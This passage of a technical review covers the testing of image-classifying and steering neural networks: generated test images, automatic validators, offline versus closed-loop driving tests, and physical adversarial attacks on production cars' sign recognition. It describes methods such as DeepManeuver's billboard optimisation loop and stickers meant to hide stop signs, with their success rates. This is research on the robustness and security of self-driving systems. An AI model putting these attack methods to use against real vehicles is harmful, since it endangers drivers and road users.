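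The SVHN house numbers are the closest match here to speed limit signs, because both are small colour photographs of digits. Nearly all the house numbers SINVAD generated looked like house numbers, but few still showed a 5, so only about 8% were usable as tests. This is to be expected when searching for images between two classes.

The DLFuzz result for house numbers is harder to explain. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, which should not make a 5 look like another digit, yet half of its valid images did not keep their original label. Some of the original photographs were probably already hard to read. Ratings of the unaltered photographs would show whether this is the cause, but Riccio and Tonella report none.

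The validity figures may also be too high. Two people judged each image, and the percentages leave out images on which they disagreed, which probably include many of the worst. For SINVAD's 20 pizza images, the two judges agreed on only ten and accepted six of those. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) handles doubtful images better by letting human judges answer "unsure" and reporting the share of such answers as a separate ambiguity score.

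### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared the three families of generative model using the same search. For each model and task, they generated 100 seeds and discarded those that the classifier already got wrong. A genetic algorithm then mutated the codes, 25 candidates at a time for up to 250 rounds, until the classifier made a mistake. In all, 364 people judged the results. The table shows how many failures were both valid and correctly labelled when the search used the larger of two mutation sizes:

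| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

The simpler models did better on digits and the diffusion model did better on photographs. Maryam and colleagues say the diffusion model produced up to 32 times as many correctly labelled images as the GAN on CIFAR-10. The figures are 37 and 5, so the true factor is about seven, and 32 is the difference between them.

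The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because they received no class, whereas the GANs received it as an input and the diffusion model received it in a prompt. The autoencoders' results are therefore weak evidence about the class-conditional autoencoder that Speth and colleagues used for GTSRB.

The diffusion model is far slower than the GAN, taking 1.9 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 compared with 1.7 milliseconds. Given the average number of search rounds, that works out to about 26 minutes of image generation per usable failure for the diffusion model and 15 seconds for the GAN. But a person would have to look through 69 GAN failures to find the 5 usable ones, compared with 87 diffusion failures to find 37. An engineer's time usually costs more than a graphics card's, so the diffusion model may well be cheaper overall.

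Larger mutations did not clearly reduce validity, perhaps because the search kept every code within the range seen in training. Truncation, which pulls codes towards the average, can also help. With truncation at 0.6, Merabishvili and colleagues raised the number of valid images from 13 to 17 out of 25 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, where most images were already valid, the number rose only from 23 to 24.

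### How automatic validators decide

People cannot inspect 86,000 signs, so testers use programs to reject bad images. One common kind relies on an autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. It calculates the reconstruction error

r(x) = ‖x − G(E(x))‖²

and rejects the image x if r(x) exceeds a threshold. The idea is that an autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

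Validators differ in how they set the threshold. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold to cut off a chosen share at the top. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01%, so SelfOracle would reject about one training image in 10,000. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced the validator DAIV, which also needs a set of images from outside the domain, such as clothing for a digit classifier. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the two sets.

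Other validators measure how much the new image differs from its seed, often by comparing features from a pretrained network, as CAGFuzz's similarity filter does. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 such measures, some based on pixels and others on network features. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations indicate a valid change. A person labels some of the image pairs it classifies with low confidence, and the classifier is then retrained on those labels. Average accuracy was 97% on two datasets, one of which showed power-grid equipment in artificial fog, rain and snow.

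Riccio and Tonella found that DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with people 78% of the time, and describe this as a good match. However, people had accepted about 90% of the images on which they agreed with each other, so a rule that accepted every image would have matched their judgement more often than either validator did.

DeepXplore's handwritten digits show how badly reconstruction error can mislead. SelfOracle accepted all 18 that people found unreadable and rejected 60 of the 75 that people could read. DeepXplore sometimes makes an image almost completely white or black, and an autoencoder can probably rebuild a nearly blank picture easily. But a clear digit on a grey background looks unlike anything in MNIST, where every background is black. On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that people had rejected.

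Reconstruction error measures how closely an image resembles the training images, not whether the sign is readable. GTSRB contains only daytime footage, so an autoencoder trained on it might poorly reconstruct a sign lit by headlights. The validator would then reject a readable image of a condition missing from the benchmark, which is what a tester wants to find. Baresi and colleagues made better use of the measure. They sorted weather and scenery by reconstruction error to find the conditions least like the steering networks' training images, and kept those as harder tests.

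Because of the same weakness, an early estimate of the share of invalid tests is probably too high. Dola and colleagues reported that 42% of the images from three generators were invalid, but they used DAIV's autoencoder rather than people to judge validity. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, DAIV rejected 63% of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while people accepted all the digits on which they agreed with one another.

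Nor do these validators check the label. Both accepted every one of SINVAD's house numbers, although so few still showed a 5.

### Realistic tests and worst cases

Kang and colleagues argue that a test is useful only if it is realistic, because crafted noise is unlikely to occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella likewise consider pixel noise more relevant to security than to ordinary use. A realistic image can still differ a lot from the original, and Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on pixel differences.

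One argument for realism is that rare conditions contribute little to the total number of errors. Suppose some kind of damage affects one sign in 10,000 and the classifier always misreads the damaged signs. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate. If light rain falls on 10% of signs and causes errors on 1% of those, it adds 0.1 points, ten times as much. An engineer with time to fix only one problem should probably choose the rain.

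This calculation does not hold when someone chooses the image on purpose. An attacker can put up the one rare sign that causes an error, and has no reason to stay within the training data. *DARTS* (2018) describes attacks built from logos and blank coloured discs, which are not traffic signs. DiffSign's pictures, which fooled two commercial cars, are another example. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 121 people judged images from several attacks, and only 21% thought DiffSign's showed a real sign, compared with 90% for ordinary signs. A filter that kept only realistic signs would have removed these images from the tests.

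Whether a logo is a fair test depends on the network. A detector can correctly report that there is no sign, so it makes a mistake if it reports one. A GTSRB classifier cannot give a right answer because it has to choose one of 43 signs, so the fault may lie with the detector that passed it the logo.

Accidents can also make signs look odd, as when a lorry bends one or a bag half covers it. If people can still read the sign but the network misreads it, the network has a real fault, however rare the damage is. Worst-case images are therefore good evidence that a fault exists, but a failure rate calculated from them doesn't predict how often drivers will encounter the fault.

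### Checks on signs and roads

Neither Riccio and Tonella nor Maryam and colleagues tested traffic signs or roads. There is little evidence on whether generated signs are valid, because neither the latent code search on GTSRB nor AdvWT included a survey asking people to name the signs.

Irshad and colleagues compared AdvWT's signs with photographs of damaged ones, using a statistical distance between the two sets of images. The distance was 25.5 for AdvWT and 37.0 for an attack that only changes colours, so AdvWT's damage was closer to real damage. But this measure compares whole sets, so a few signs with missing digits would hardly change it. Riccio and Tonella's survey design would suit signs well. People would see each image and choose from the list of sign classes or "not a traffic sign", a check that speed limit signs need most.

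Road images have had a more direct test. Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of original and repainted frames and asked whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The automatic check, which compares the outline of the road in both frames, gave these results:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
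| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of all 87 image pairs, but it accepted 13% of the 23 images in which people saw a different road. It also discarded a quarter of the good images, which wastes time but distorts the failure count less than accepting bad ones. This check suits lane keeping better than reconstruction error does because it ignores unusual scenery and depends only on what should determine the steering. However, the participants judged images from the diffusion models, while the driving tests used frames repainted by CycleGANs trained to imitate those models.

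Testers have relied on simple rules to check the shapes of generated roads. *XMutant* (2025), which studies a fuzzer that uses explanations of a network's output to guide its mutations, required a road to start and end at different points, stay inside a square and never cross itself. The researchers did not validate the roads further, by hand or automatically. A road can satisfy all three rules and still have a bend too sharp for even a perfect steering network to follow at the car's speed. Testers could catch many such roads by having a careful driver or a conventional controller attempt them at the same speed.

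## Does a wrong answer on one image mean that the car would fail?

A classifier that misreads a valid picture of a sign has made a mistake, but the car may not act on that one reading. It photographs each sign many times as it approaches, and its software may combine the readings before acting. A steering network issues a new command many times a second, so the next command can correct an error or add to it.

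### From one frame to many

Suppose a classifier misreads a damaged sign in 30% of frames, and the car accepts whichever answer wins a majority of five frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least three wrong answers is

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Voting therefore roughly halves the error rate, but it only helps while the classifier is right on more than half of the frames. If the classifier is wrong on 60% of frames, the majority vote is wrong 68% of the time.

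Errors in successive frames are seldom independent, because the rust or the sticker is still there in the next frame. In the extreme case, the classifier misreads 30% of frames because 30% of the signs are damaged and it misreads those signs every time. A majority vote across frames is then wrong for every damaged sign, or 30% of all signs. A failure rate calculated from separate generated images can't distinguish this case from one in which the errors are independent. A tester could distinguish them with GTSRB, which has 30 images of each sign, by adding the same damage to all 30 and checking whether the errors are scattered or continuous.

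How long an error lasts also matters for steering. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles is driving at 30 km/h with its front wheels pointing 2.5 degrees too far to the left. If the error lasts for one frame at 30 frames per second, the car's heading changes by about a quarter of a degree, which the next command can easily correct. If it lasts for 2.7 seconds, the car ends up about four metres off course. Smaller errors can also build up, because each one moves the car a little further from the centre of the lane and makes the view less like the images the network learned from.

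### Do offline tests predict driving failures?

Testers of lane keeping networks usually measure errors on fixed images first and then let the network drive in a simulator, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes. Testing on fixed images needs far fewer resources, but *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that it doesn't predict how the network will drive, because nobody can trace how small errors on single images lead to a failure.

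Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran offline and closed-loop tests on three networks from the Udacity competition. They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator, with different roads, weather and surroundings. In the offline test, the simulator supplied images and correct steering angles for each scenario, and a network failed if its average steering error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network drove the same scenario and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

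| Network | Passed both | Failed only closed-loop | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Almost all the disagreements were failures that the offline test missed. Together, the three networks failed 224 of 270 drives, and the offline test missed 150 of those failures.

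A large offline error was a good warning, since 74 of the 76 drives with one ended in failure. But it added little information, because 83% of all drives failed. Passing the offline test was even less informative, because 77% of the drives that passed it still failed.

Ul Haq and colleagues blame small errors that build up. In one scenario, the error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Their offline threshold may also be too lenient. They calculated that a car travelling at 30 km/h with an error of 2.5 degrees would be one metre off course after 2.7 seconds. This is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but a constant steering error curves the car's path, which is why the drift in the earlier example was four metres. They report that halving the threshold would not change their conclusion.

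They also looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough, using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule, which covered some straight roads for Chauffeur, predicted agreement correctly only 71% of the time.

In a replication, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected that averaging errors over a whole drive can hide a burst of them just before the car leaves the road. They also pointed out that the simulator's autopilot, which supplied the steering angles treated as correct, follows a different path from the network, so the two see different images and the autopilot's angle may be wrong for the network's position.

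Stocco and colleagues trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it around an 11-metre track. In each setting, each network had 18 scenarios in which image changes such as fog and blur made it fail, and 18 in which it did not fail. For the failures, they scored only the last three seconds before the car left the road. They compared the network's steering angle on each frame with the human driver's angle on the most similar training image from the same part of the track.

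In simulation, the offline and closed-loop results now agreed in 94% of scenarios for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. With the physical car, they agreed in 83% for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. The offline test missed only four of the 72 failures. It missed many more when the researchers instead scored whole simulated drives, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, although the paper's table and text give different counts.

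The physical tests also produced nine false alarms, in which the offline error was large but the car drove safely. The researchers examined Autumn's false alarms and found that the network drove differently from the person it had learned from. On one right-hand bend, the person steered about 10 degrees and the network 16.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The replication found the errors in images from the last three seconds before a failure, which a tester can pick out only after the car has failed. It therefore doesn't show that an offline test can predict a failure. An ordinary test set contains few such images because it comes from a driver who stays in the lane. DeepRoad's counts of steering changes in snow and rain also come from recorded frames, so they don't show how many of the changes would have taken a car off the road. The closed-loop tests by Baresi and colleagues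 and by Lambertenghi and colleagues avoid this limitation.

A failure in a simulator doesn't prove that the car would fail on the road. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real footage that required similar steering. For Autumn and Komanda, the average error on the simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For Chauffeur, only 66% of the pairs were this close, and in the rest its error was larger on the simulated images. A tester who relied on the simulator would therefore overestimate Chauffeur's errors. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of simulated and physical driving tests, in which about 60% of the results transferred.

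### Updating the image as the car moves

To make a car leave the road, a tester usually has to mislead the network for several seconds while the car's view keeps changing. *DeepBillboard* (2020) designs a single picture for a roadside billboard, optimising it over a series of frames recorded on a normal drive so that it misleads the network from many points along the route. The paper's stated aim is to go beyond digital changes to pixels, which may never occur in the physical world.

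In the original tests of DeepBillboard, the average steering error was 8.8 degrees. But von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, point out that the car in those tests did not act on the network's output and stayed close to the route the picture was designed for. If the car had followed the output, it would have left that route, and its camera would have viewed the billboard from a different angle, where the picture might no longer work. A car's steering also takes time to respond, which weakens the effect of a brief error.

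DeepManeuver therefore revises the picture while a simulated car drives past:

1. The simulator moves the car one step and records the new frame, along with the steering that the car carried out.
2. Projected gradient descent revises the picture, using all the frames so far.
3. The simulator puts the revised picture on the billboard, and the car takes its next step.
4. The loop ends when the car is about to leave the road or has passed the billboard.

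At step n, the search looks for the change η to the billboard that minimises

L₁( N(xₙ + η), target ) + Σₜ L₂( N(xₜ + η), ψₜ )

where N is the steering network, xₙ is the newest frame, and the sum runs over all earlier frames xₜ. The first term pushes the network towards the target, such as full left. The second keeps its output on each earlier frame close to ψₜ, the steering that the car carried out at the time. Without the second term, a revision might work from the car's current position but no longer bring the car there. The finished picture then stays fixed during the test drives.

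Von Stein and colleagues tested a DAVE-2 network in the BeamNG simulator. They tried to force the car off three roads in each direction, using three levels of detail in the picture. For each of these 18 combinations, they made 50 pictures with each method and drove past each picture ten times. On average, DeepManeuver succeeded in 46.9% of drives and DeepBillboard in 26.1%. A version of DeepBillboard with added noise and extra recorded frames reached 38.3%. These two additions therefore account for more than half of DeepManeuver's advantage over DeepBillboard, and following the car's movement accounts for the remaining gap of just under nine percentage points.

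Whether the car left the road depended more on the network's weaknesses than on the method. Every method could force the car off the right side of the straight road in at least 88% of drives. On the left side of the same road, DeepBillboard succeeded in three of 1,500 drives and DeepManeuver in about 26%. The researchers suggest that the network had overfitted to right turns, which were more common in its training data.

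DeepManeuver used a rebuilt version of DeepBillboard for its comparison because the published code did not run, and it trained its driving network just well enough to drive consistently on one track. DeepManeuver is also slower, taking up to 405 seconds per picture compared with 53 for DeepBillboard. Both methods optimise a billboard's pixels instead of extracting features, but the same loop could in principle revise a latent code or fog density as the car moves.

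### Printed signs and production cars

Production cars are harder to test because the tester can't inspect the network or the software that handles its output. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed limit signs until a classifier they had trained on GTSRB misread them. They allowed only changes in shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage.

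They displayed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed them from various angles and distances, and kept about 100 that misled a second classifier in more than 90% of views. They then chose a final set from these by hand, printed it at full size, and drove a production car past it at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap.

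The 40% covers only signs that passed this selection, so it is not a failure rate for altered signs in general. It includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. It leaves out signs that the car ignored, because Morgulis and colleagues considered ignoring an altered sign a reasonable defence. A missing speed limit could still be a failure for a driver who relies on the display.

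In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did count missing signs. They tested four recent car models from leading brands, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They made the stickers with three published methods, each applied to two publicly available detectors. Using only the signs that each car could recognise, they had 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, and they tested each combination in three drives.

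Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.67%). Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on detectors other than the ones the stickers were designed for. A sticker that misleads several research detectors may therefore have no effect on a production car.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found one possible reason for the difference. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign must prevent every detection on the way, while a single false detection is enough to make the car report a sign that doesn't exist.

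To estimate the effect, divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack works in any one stretch with probability x, independently of the others, its chances of success over the whole approach are

xᵐ for hiding a sign, and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for making a false one appear

With x = 0.5 and five stretches, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign appears about 97% of the time. An average over frames would give 50% for both. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to the three hiding methods, tested on the detectors they were designed for. The success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

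These lower figures depend on the stretches being independent, which is doubtful for the same reason as with the five-frame vote. If a sticker works throughout half of all approaches and fails throughout the rest, it hides the sign 50% of the time, however many stretches there are. The tests on real cars look more like this case, since every combination worked in all three runs or in none.

Memory can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate either. None of the six stickers worked on the one car that kept signs in memory for less than 20 seconds, and the only car that any sticker fooled had a longer memory. Four cars are too few to settle the question, and the car with the shorter memory may still track signs for a few seconds.

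The low test speed probably made it harder to hide the sign. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave a car about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph, it would have less than four. If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it has about a 10% chance of hiding it for all 22 seconds and a 66% chance of hiding it for four. The result could therefore understate the risk at normal speeds.

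Memory may also help to explain why DiffSign's pictures, which detectors mistake for signs, worked so well on commercial cars.

### Stickers and patches on the road

In the best-known test of lane detection on a production car, Tencent's Keen Security Lab examined a Tesla in 2019. According to Morgulis and colleagues' summary, heavy blurring of a lane marking could stop the car from detecting it, and stickers on the road could make it detect a lane that didn't exist. At the time, nobody had demonstrated the false lane in real driving conditions. An error in a lane detector's output doesn't show how far the car would move, because a separate controller decides the steering.

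In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues designed a road patch that looks like dirt to mislead OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Their design accounted for how each steering error changes the next camera view. The patch was effective in simulation and on a scale model of a road, which is weaker evidence than a test with a full-sized car.

Von Stein and colleagues object to a related method, which paints markings on the road, because it assumes that someone can change large parts of a highly regulated surface. The objection is fair when the method is used as an attack, but it matters less for testing, because tar seams, old repairs and half-removed markings appear on roads without any attacker.

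### Do the results carry over to feature-based images?

Most of these physical tests optimised pixels, so they are only indirect evidence about images made by changing features. They show that changes to a sign can still affect what a production car reports after being printed and viewed in daylight by a moving camera. But only two of the 30 combinations of sticker and car worked, so success against one network may be little evidence of success against another. AdvWT's damage also transferred only partly to other classifiers, and its physical test did not involve a car.

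Feature-based damage might transfer to production cars better than pixel patterns. A sticker optimised for one detector can exploit details that other detectors don't use, whereas heavy rust over a digit removes information that any network needs. But manufacturers can collect photographs of rusty signs and train on them, which is harder to do for every possible pixel pattern. Nobody in these studies drove production cars past both kinds of sign, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

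Wang and colleagues tested whether a car misses a sign or detects one that isn't there, but a worn speed limit sign may also cause the car to read 30 as 80. They left such misreadings to future work and noted that the result would depend on how the car's memory handles conflicting readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the result depends on how the sign looks from far away, when it covers only a few pixels. If later readings replace earlier ones, the displayed speed limit depends on the last view before the car passes the sign. A tester who doesn't know which rule a car uses would have to generate the same damage at every distance from which the car can see the sign.
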